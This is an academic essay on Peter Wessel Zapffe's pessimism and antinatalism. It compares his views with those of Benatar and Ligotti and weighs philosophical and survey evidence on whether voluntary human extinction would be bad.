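Suppose a couple could have a child whose life would contain 100 units of pleasure and 1 of pain. Subtracting the pain from the pleasure gives a balance of 99, but Benatar compares existing with never existing separately for pain and for pleasure. In his view, never existing is better with respect to pain, because it avoids 1 unit, and no worse with respect to pleasure, because nobody would exist to miss the 100 units. Never existing therefore has one advantage and no disadvantage, even if the pleasure rose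 to a million units. David Boonin put a similar case to Benatar, a "Lucky Child" with a million units of pleasure and 100 of pain. Benatar replied that the child is lucky compared with other children but still "not lucky enough".

Campbell Brown quotes a passage from Benatar's book saying that a life with no pain at all would be "neither a harm nor a benefit". So far as the child's own interests go, Benatar's argument rules out starting a life with 100 units of pleasure and 1 of pain, because of that one unit of pain. Zapffe's argument, as Moen reconstructs it, does not rule out starting such a life, since anyone could reasonably expect it to be worth living.

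Benatar supports the asymmetry by claiming that it best explains four common judgements:

- People have a duty not to create miserable lives but no duty to create happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for that child's sake, but not strange to avoid having one because the child would suffer.
- Parents can regret, for a child's sake, having created a life of suffering. Nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who never existed, having failed to create a happy one.
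- People are rightly sad about suffering in distant places, but they do not mourn the happy inhabitants that an empty planet might have had.

In *Benatar's Anti-Natalism*, Christian Piller (2022) accepts both entries on the right of the table but argues that Benatar cannot combine them. Benatar judges the absence of pain from the standpoint of someone who exists, for whom it would be better. But he judges the absence of pleasure from the standpoint of someone who never exists, for whom it is no worse because nothing is better or worse for a person who isn't there. Reversing the standpoints would count the pleasures of existence and ignore its pains, so a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 100 of pain would be a benefit. Piller concludes that this argument and Benatar's are both invalid.

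Benatar had already answered a related objection from Harman, who suggested that absent pleasure could be bad in the same way that absent pain is good. In a 2013 passage that Piller quotes, Benatar concedes that this view is consistent, but he rejects it because it would leave the four common judgements unexplained.

Critics offer other explanations. Piller suggests that a miserable child would have a complaint against its parents, whereas a happy child who was never conceived could not have one. Benatar rejected a similar proposal from Rivka Weinberg as selective, because it considers only what happens when people break a duty. If someone kept a duty to create a happy child, he says, that child would exist and benefit. But this selectivity is usual. When people ask whether an act was wrong, they look for someone it wronged, not for someone who would have gained from a different act.

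Benatar's example of the empty planet is harder for his critics to answer, because it doesn't involve duty. Still, the fact that we don't grieve for imaginary people is weak support for concluding that a life with one pinprick in it is worse than no life. Piller's objection is stronger, because Benatar still switches between standpoints even if his argument explains other judgements.

The asymmetry would not settle the matter even if it were sound. Kaila Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts it but denies that it makes never existing better. Benatar says that it shows only that coming into existence is a harm, and that he must appeal to the quality of human life to show how large the harm is. A harm as small as one unit of pain might matter less than the parents' happiness. Erik Magnusson (2019) argues that Benatar's case rests mainly on the quality-of-life argument. If so, Benatar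 is much closer to Zapffe than the table suggests, and both depend on showing that people's lives are worse than they think.

There is no evidence that Benatar took any of this from Zapffe. He published an early version of the asymmetry argument in 1997, when the only English translation of Zapffe's essay was in an anthology on deep ecology. When Dierna (2024) asked him in an interview how he had arrived at antinatalism, he said it had seemed obvious for as long as he could remember. Benatar's university page lists Moen's work on Zapffe among the responses to his book, but this shows only that a later reader connected the two men.

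### Ligotti's conspiracy

Zapffe clearly influenced Thomas Ligotti, an American writer of supernatural horror born in 1953, who dedicated the first edition of *The Conspiracy Against the Human Race* (2010) to Zapffe's memory. Ossi Turpeinen (2024) traces this influence in *Malignantly Useless*. Like Zapffe, Ligotti begins by imagining the moment when humans first became self-conscious, and he adopts Zapffe's ideas of a surplus of consciousness and four defences against it. These defences are the conspiracy of his title, because they allow people to go on living and reproducing without facing their situation. Ligotti also follows Zapffe in describing his own book as an example of sublimation.

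Ligotti's main addition is the image of people as puppets that have come to life in some unnatural way and only imagine that they have selves and free will. He draws on the history of horror fiction as much as on philosophy, and he writes of "something pernicious that makes a nightmare of our world". Zapffe, by contrast, thought that nature is indifferent and that people suffer partly because they are freer than other animals and must decide things for themselves. Ligotti's puppets also lack the greatness that Zapffe considered essential to tragedy.

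Ligotti shares Zapffe's hope for an end to reproduction. According to an online review, *“The Conspiracy against the Human Race,” by Thomas Ligotti*, he imagines that "the last of us" might also be "the best of us" and stop having children. The reviewer also finds hints that these last people might destroy all other life, either to take revenge on nature or to prevent another species from developing the same affliction. Zapffe's messiah does not propose destroying other life.

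### Was Zapffe an antinatalist?

Ligotti's book introduced many English-speaking readers to Zapffe. Silviya Serafimova (2024) argues in *‘Conspiracy against Humanity’* that it misled them, because Ligotti relied too heavily on the 1933 essay and so mistook Zapffe for an antinatalist. She thinks this label simplifies Zapffe's mature account of tragedy, in which people face conflicts on several fronts at once.

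Other scholars read him differently. Masahiro Morioka, in *What is Antinatalism?* (2021), uses "antinatalism" for the view that no human being, or no sentient creature of any kind, ought to be born. He takes Zapffe to favour an end to reproduction, as does Moen. Tangenes writes that the only escape from the human predicament as Zapffe sees it "should be to discontinue the human race".

The essay supports them, though with some room for doubt, since the command comes from a fictional character whom the crowd then kills. Zapffe's note that he is not making "fantastic reform proposals" refers to his complaint about people who explore uncharted land by aeroplane, not to the messiah. Just before the messiah appears, Zapffe writes in his own voice that if one follows his reasoning to the end, "the conclusion is not in doubt".

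Better evidence comes from "Fragments of an Interview", which the newspaper *Aftenposten* published in 1959. Here Zapffe says in his own voice, rather than a messiah's, that humanity should withdraw willingly and that a two-child policy could make its end painless. This would reduce the population slowly, because some people have no children and some children die before they can become parents. He adds that "no future triumph or metamorphosis" can justify ruining a human being against his will. He is talking about people whom a group sacrifices for its own benefit, but the principle could also apply to a child who must suffer for the species to continue.

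The interview is strong evidence that Zapffe wanted reproduction to end, and it came long after *On the Tragic*, so he had not abandoned the idea. He is therefore an antinatalist in Morioka's sense. He does not clearly hold the stricter view that having a child is always wrong, because a two-child policy allows people to have children. Serafimova is right that the label leaves out most of his philosophy, but it is still accurate.

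An essay that won the University of Oslo's Zapffe Prize in 2017 argues that Zapffe's theory of tragedy does not commit him to this conclusion. A person's downfall is tragic only if that person has shown some greatness, so a tragic life cannot be meaningless, and the tragedy itself gives it meaning. If so, Zapffe cannot object to having children on the ground that human life has no meaning. The essay does not recommend having children either, and leaves prospective parents to ask whether they should create someone whose life can have only a tragic meaning.

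This argument uses Zapffe's own definition cleverly, but he wanted a meaning that would make the distribution of suffering just, and greatness in defeat does not provide that. It also does not help people who suffer without a chance to show greatness. An infant who dies in pain has no tragic meaning to offset the pain, and her parents could not have ruled out such a life beforehand.

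## Whether the end of humanity would be bad

The end of humanity can mean the process of dying out or the state afterwards, when there are no people. The philosopher Émile Torres, who published a history of the subject, *Human Extinction*, in 2023, calls the process "going extinct" and the state "being extinct". Someone may dread the process, with its deaths and lonely last survivors, and still see nothing bad in an Earth without people.

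It also matters whether people die out because they all choose to have no children or because somebody kills them. Zapffe's messiah asks only for voluntary childlessness, so the Earth would fall silent, as he says, once the last people had grown old and died.

On May 17, 2025, a man set off a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring others. According to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, he was motivated by antinatalism and "pro-mortalism", the belief that nobody should be born without consenting and that it is best not to exist.

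Antinatalism does not support such violence. Anyone who objects to imposing harm on people without their consent must object all the more to bombing them. Antinatalism also does not obviously imply that people would be better off dead. Benatar denies that it does, because death annihilates people and deprives them of the good things left in their lives. Leak (2026) examines both reasons in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* and describes the question as unresolved.

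### How long dying out would take

If every woman had one child, each generation would be about half the size of the last. If the 8 billion people now alive count as one generation, the 33rd generation after them would have about one member. At thirty years to a generation, this would take roughly a thousand years.

Humanity would take far longer to die out under Zapffe's two-child policy. If each generation were 90% as large as the last, a population of 8 billion would last about 217 generations, or some 6,500 years.

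If people stopped having children, humanity would end within one long lifetime. In *Human Extinction*, the demographers Swanson and Tayman (2025) projected how the population would change if births had stopped in 2024. It would fall from 8.1 billion to 4.5 billion by 2064 and 480 million by 2104. The last people would die by 2134, assuming nobody lives beyond 110.

Humanity would end this way only if everyone stopped having children. If 1% of people refused and their descendants increased by 1% a year, the population would return to 8 billion in less than 500 years. These people would also come from the families least willing to listen to the messiah.

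### The last generation

In Swanson and Tayman's projection, life without births might be easier at first. By 2044 there are no children or teenagers to support, and people aged 20 to 64 make up 81% of the population, compared with 57% in 2024. But by 2075 almost half of all people are 65 or older, and from 2089 everyone is. Swanson and Tayman suggest that without younger people to provide care, humanity would effectively be gone by then. That date seems too early, because when they repeat the projection with United Nations data, 2.4 billion people are still alive in 2085. All of them are over 60, but many people in their sixties can grow food and nurse a neighbour. By the end of the century, though, there would be hundreds of millions of frail people and hardly anyone fit to look after them.

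Benatar doesn't deny this. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) quotes him as writing that "the structures of society would gradually break down" around the final generation. He answers that humanity will die out eventually, so some generation has to be the last. Having more children passes the hardship on to other people, and everyone born in the meantime suffers as well. He allows that a gradual decline might be justified if it spared people enough harm.

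In a gradual decline with one child per woman, the later generations (4 billion, 2 billion, 1 billion and so on) would add up to about 8 billion people. An antinatalist would have to create those lives to give today's young people a more comfortable old age. That would be a terrible trade if the lives were bad and no sacrifice if they were good, so Benatar's answer persuades only those who already accept his view of procreation.

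Zapffe's own theory of the defences raises a further difficulty for him. The last generation would have no children to anchor them and no future to believe in. Torres discusses the philosopher Ernest Partridge, who thought that people need to care about something that will outlast them and that certain extinction would cast a shadow over everything they did. If Zapffe and Partridge are right, the people who obeyed the messiah would be more exposed to cosmic panic than anyone before them.

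### The loss of the future

Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of people after extinction would be bad too. Some think it would be a loss beyond the harm to the people who died. Others think extinction is bad only because of what it does to existing people, and a few think the absence of people would be an improvement.

The best-known argument for a further loss comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. If 99% of people died today, 80 million would be left to rebuild, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the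 deaths of the last 1% could prevent nearly all of its history.

Torres calls positions like Parfit's "further-loss" views. Discussing Torres's book in *La dictadura del futuro*, Mantella explains that many of their supporters are utilitarians who think that happiness is good in itself, whoever enjoys it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick concluded that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable. This refusal is what the messiah asks for, and Sidgwick condemned it even if everyone agreed to it and nobody suffered. Other supporters care more about unfinished work. The philosopher Günther Anders thought extinction would be a second death for earlier generations, because nobody would remember them. Torres would also regret it if humanity disappeared before science had finished explaining the world, but treats this as a personal preference, not a moral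 claim.

Parfit's argument depends on whether future lives would be good, however many there are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live. If their lives would be good, preventing them would be an enormous loss. Zapffe could accept the estimate and draw the opposite conclusion, since 10¹⁶ bad lives would be an enormous evil.

### Harm to the living

The Israeli philosopher David Heyd (2023) rejects the idea of a further loss. In *The End of Humanity*, he argues that nothing has value unless there are people to value it, so it makes no sense to ask whether a world without people would be better or worse. He also thinks that a meaningful life requires humanity to last only a few more generations. Few people despair at the thought that humanity may be gone in a million years.

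Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion through contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain or early death to existing people, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. She rejects the first because someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and the second because a civilisation is not a person who can be owed a justification.

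Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick dismiss the claims of possible people too quickly. They draw on Parfit's later suggestion that existing can be good for someone without being better for that person than never existing. If so, possible people might have some claim to exist, though it would be weaker than existing people's claim to be helped.

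That claim is hard to reconcile with how people think about ordinary families. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, gives the example of a third child she could have had but didn't. Hardly anyone would say that she wronged this child, and it is not clear who would be wronged if everyone else made the same choice. Finneron-Burns and Heyd can easily explain this judgment, but it is harder for them to explain why many people would still feel that something terrible had happened if humanity ended peacefully.

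Their position would permit, though not require, what the messiah asks, provided that people chose it freely and the last of them did not suffer too much. Heyd's argument also works against anyone who praises the silence, because if an Earth without people cannot be worse than this one, it cannot be better either. But for Zapffe it would be enough if the lives that people would otherwise create were bad for those who lived them, even if the silence itself were not good.

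### The asteroid

Benatar thinks the absence of people would be better, as long as it came about because nobody had children. His asymmetry argument applies even to very happy lives. Roberts points out that an antinatalist must therefore call extinction obligatory even if every future person would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. This is a serious objection to Benatar, but not to Zapffe, whose case rests on the claim that most lives are bad.

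The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp supports a similar conclusion without relying on the asymmetry. In *Pessimism about the Future* (2022) he imagines a huge asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Most people would call the impact a disaster, but Crisp points out that it would also prevent billions of hours of agony. He argues that it is as reasonable to think no amount of happiness could make up for a single hour of torture by electric shock as to think some amount could. If no amount could, the impact would be good overall, because the future will certainly contain such hours. Crisp doesn't claim that the impact would be good, only that this view is no less reasonable than optimism or suspending judgement.

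Crisp discusses two objections. One involves a series of hours that starts with the pain of a hangnail and gets slightly worse at each step until it reaches torture. Somewhere along the series, a tiny increase would turn a pain that happiness can outweigh into one that nothing can outweigh. Crisp replies that people can tell a bald man from a hairy one without knowing which hair makes the difference. This helps only partly, because very little depends on one hair, whereas one small step in the series would decide whether any amount of happiness could outweigh the pain.

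The other objection is that many people would accept an immensely long and happy life with the hour of torture scattered across it as 3,600 separate seconds. Crisp answers that torture consists partly of dread, humiliation and despair, which take time to develop and would be missing from isolated seconds. That seems right, and it explains why the hour is so much worse than the seconds added together, but it doesn't show that nothing could outweigh the hour.

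Crisp also notes that most people who judge these cases have never been tortured. Those who have may be unable to remember the pain fully, as the writer Harriet Martineau found with the pain of a tumour. This is a good reason for comfortable people to be less confident in their judgments. But Crisp's argument doesn't depend on Zapffe's claim that humans have a surplus of consciousness. It concerns the extreme suffering of a minority, whereas Zapffe thought something was wrong with human life in general.

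Matti Häyry, a Finnish philosopher, and Amanda Sukenick, an antinatalist activist, also accept extinction, but only if people choose it. In *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption* (2024), they consider whether an antinatalist could oppose births and treat extinction as a side effect. They test this with the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic principle that sometimes permits an act with a bad result if the person doesn't intend that result or use it as a means. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient painkillers that also shorten his life, but may not kill him to end his pain. Häyry and Sukenick doubt that the doctrine helps someone who wants to prevent future lives because those lives would be bad. Such a person would not try to avoid extinction even if they could, since survival would mean more of those lives.

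They are right about Zapffe, who never treated extinction as an unfortunate side effect. But he depends on the argument from the poor quality of all lives, which they call unconvincing. They argue instead that parents wrong their children by teaching them, before they can judge for themselves, that having children gives life meaning.

### What the public thinks

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They asked 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone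 dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Each participant saw one of five versions of the question. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
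| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity has a long and very happy future unless it dies out | 77% | 67% |

As Parfit had guessed, most people focused on the victims when given no prompt. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern among 196 Oxford students. Without a prompt, 37% found extinction uniquely bad, compared with 77% when the alternative was a very happy future. Among 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause, the figures were 86% and 95%.

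The version about sterility is closest to the messiah's request. Fewer than half of the participants who saw it found extinction uniquely bad, and in the American sample the difference from the first version could be due to chance. But more than 80% in each country ranked universal sterility as the worst outcome. These participants were judging a catastrophe that people had not chosen, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would judge a voluntary end.

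More recent surveys also found that most people think human extinction would be bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 436 Americans and 143 Chinese participants about extinction within the next hundred years. Between 66% and 70% in each survey called it bad, and between 7% and 9% called it good. Most pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, but on average participants thought extinction would be bad even without suffering.

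This is evidence about what people believe and what affects their answers. It shows that few share the messiah's view and that many change their minds about Parfit's comparison when someone mentions the future. Participants cared how good that future would be, but the researchers never asked them to consider a miserable future, which would have been a fairer test of agreement with Zapffe.

Majority opinion cannot establish whether future lives will be good or whether people who never exist have any claim on the living. The surveys give a pessimist good reason to look for mistakes in his argument, but they don't identify any.

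### Changing human nature

Moen thinks that even someone who accepts Zapffe's pessimism should not accept his solution. If human biology causes the suffering, changing that biology might remove it. Drugs or genetic changes could make people much less prone to dread and much more capable of happiness. The worse life is now, the more such changes could improve it. Moen adds that pessimists have little reason to fear the risks of these changes, since they already prefer extinction to life as it is. If the changes worked, a child could reasonably expect a life worth living, and Zapffe's case against having children would fail.

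Zapffe discussed such technology only briefly. In a conversation with the philosopher Herman Tønnessen, he dismissed it as distraction and argued that progress brings less and less satisfaction. A farmer who expands from two acres to four, he said, is at least as happy about it as one who expands from two hundred to four hundred. That may be true of farms, but it doesn't apply to a treatment that changes how much happiness people can feel. In *On the Tragic*, he mentioned Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and the idea of removing the metaphysical need by controlling people's genes. He called this a mere curiosity because so little supported the speculation. His doubt about whether it could be done was reasonable in 1941, but it gives no reason to object if it becomes possible.

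A defender of Zapffe could call a drug against cosmic panic merely a fifth defence. Moen replies that it would still reduce the suffering, which he takes to be the real problem. The defender would then have to say that losing the metaphysical need is bad in itself. Torres distinguishes the end of the biological species from the end of whatever people value about being human, and a Zapffean might think that Moen's cure would cause the second without the first. This view is coherent, but it no longer rests on the badness of suffering.

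A better reply is that a pessimist does have something to lose by waiting. Moen says about 140 million people are born each year. At that rate, some 7 billion would be born if the research took fifty years to succeed, and on Zapffe's view most of their lives would be bad. His refusal to ruin anyone for a future triumph seems to rule out creating those people for the sake of their happier descendants. The research might also fail, or give someone the means to make people suffer more.

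Häyry and Sukenick have a different reason to doubt the philosopher David Pearce's 1995 proposal to abolish suffering through biotechnology. They regard it as an outdated product of 1990s optimism that has not been borne out. Pearce answers that humanity will never agree to die out, whereas abolishing suffering is only a technical problem. Zapffe's own story supports him on the first point, since the crowd kills the messiah. Neither plan is close to success, but a working treatment could help people one at a time, while universal childlessness would end humanity only if nearly everyone took part.

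### The animals left behind

Moen's other objection is that human extinction would end human suffering, but wild animals would go on starving, falling ill and eating one another. There might be more of them, because forests and grasslands would spread over abandoned farms and cities, and most of them would die before adulthood. Moen suggests that phasing out humanity would be a kind of repression, since it would remove the only minds that understand the horror and leave the horror in place. He would prefer people to use their intelligence to reduce the horror, and he cites Pearce's hope that humans will one day redesign ecosystems.

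Zapffe can't easily dismiss the suffering of animals, since the hunter in his essay feels compassion for everything alive. Human extinction would at least end the despair he considered unique to humans, but it wouldn't help an animal being eaten alive by a predator.

A defender could point out that people also cause a great deal of animal suffering. They slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many after short lives in crowded sheds, and this would stop if there were no people. But there would also be more wild animals, and nobody knows how to confidently weigh their lives against the suffering avoided. It is therefore unclear whether animals as a whole would be better off.

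The defender could also doubt that people will ever rescue wild animals. People have shown little interest in it, and redesigning an ecosystem could go badly wrong. Even if they might succeed, it would be odd for Zapffe to accept that parents should create suffering children so that the children's descendants can help wild animals, because he had condemned using people for a purpose they never chose. Moen's objection therefore shows that the messiah's remedy would not silence the Earth and would leave most of its pain in place, but not that humanity has a duty to continue.
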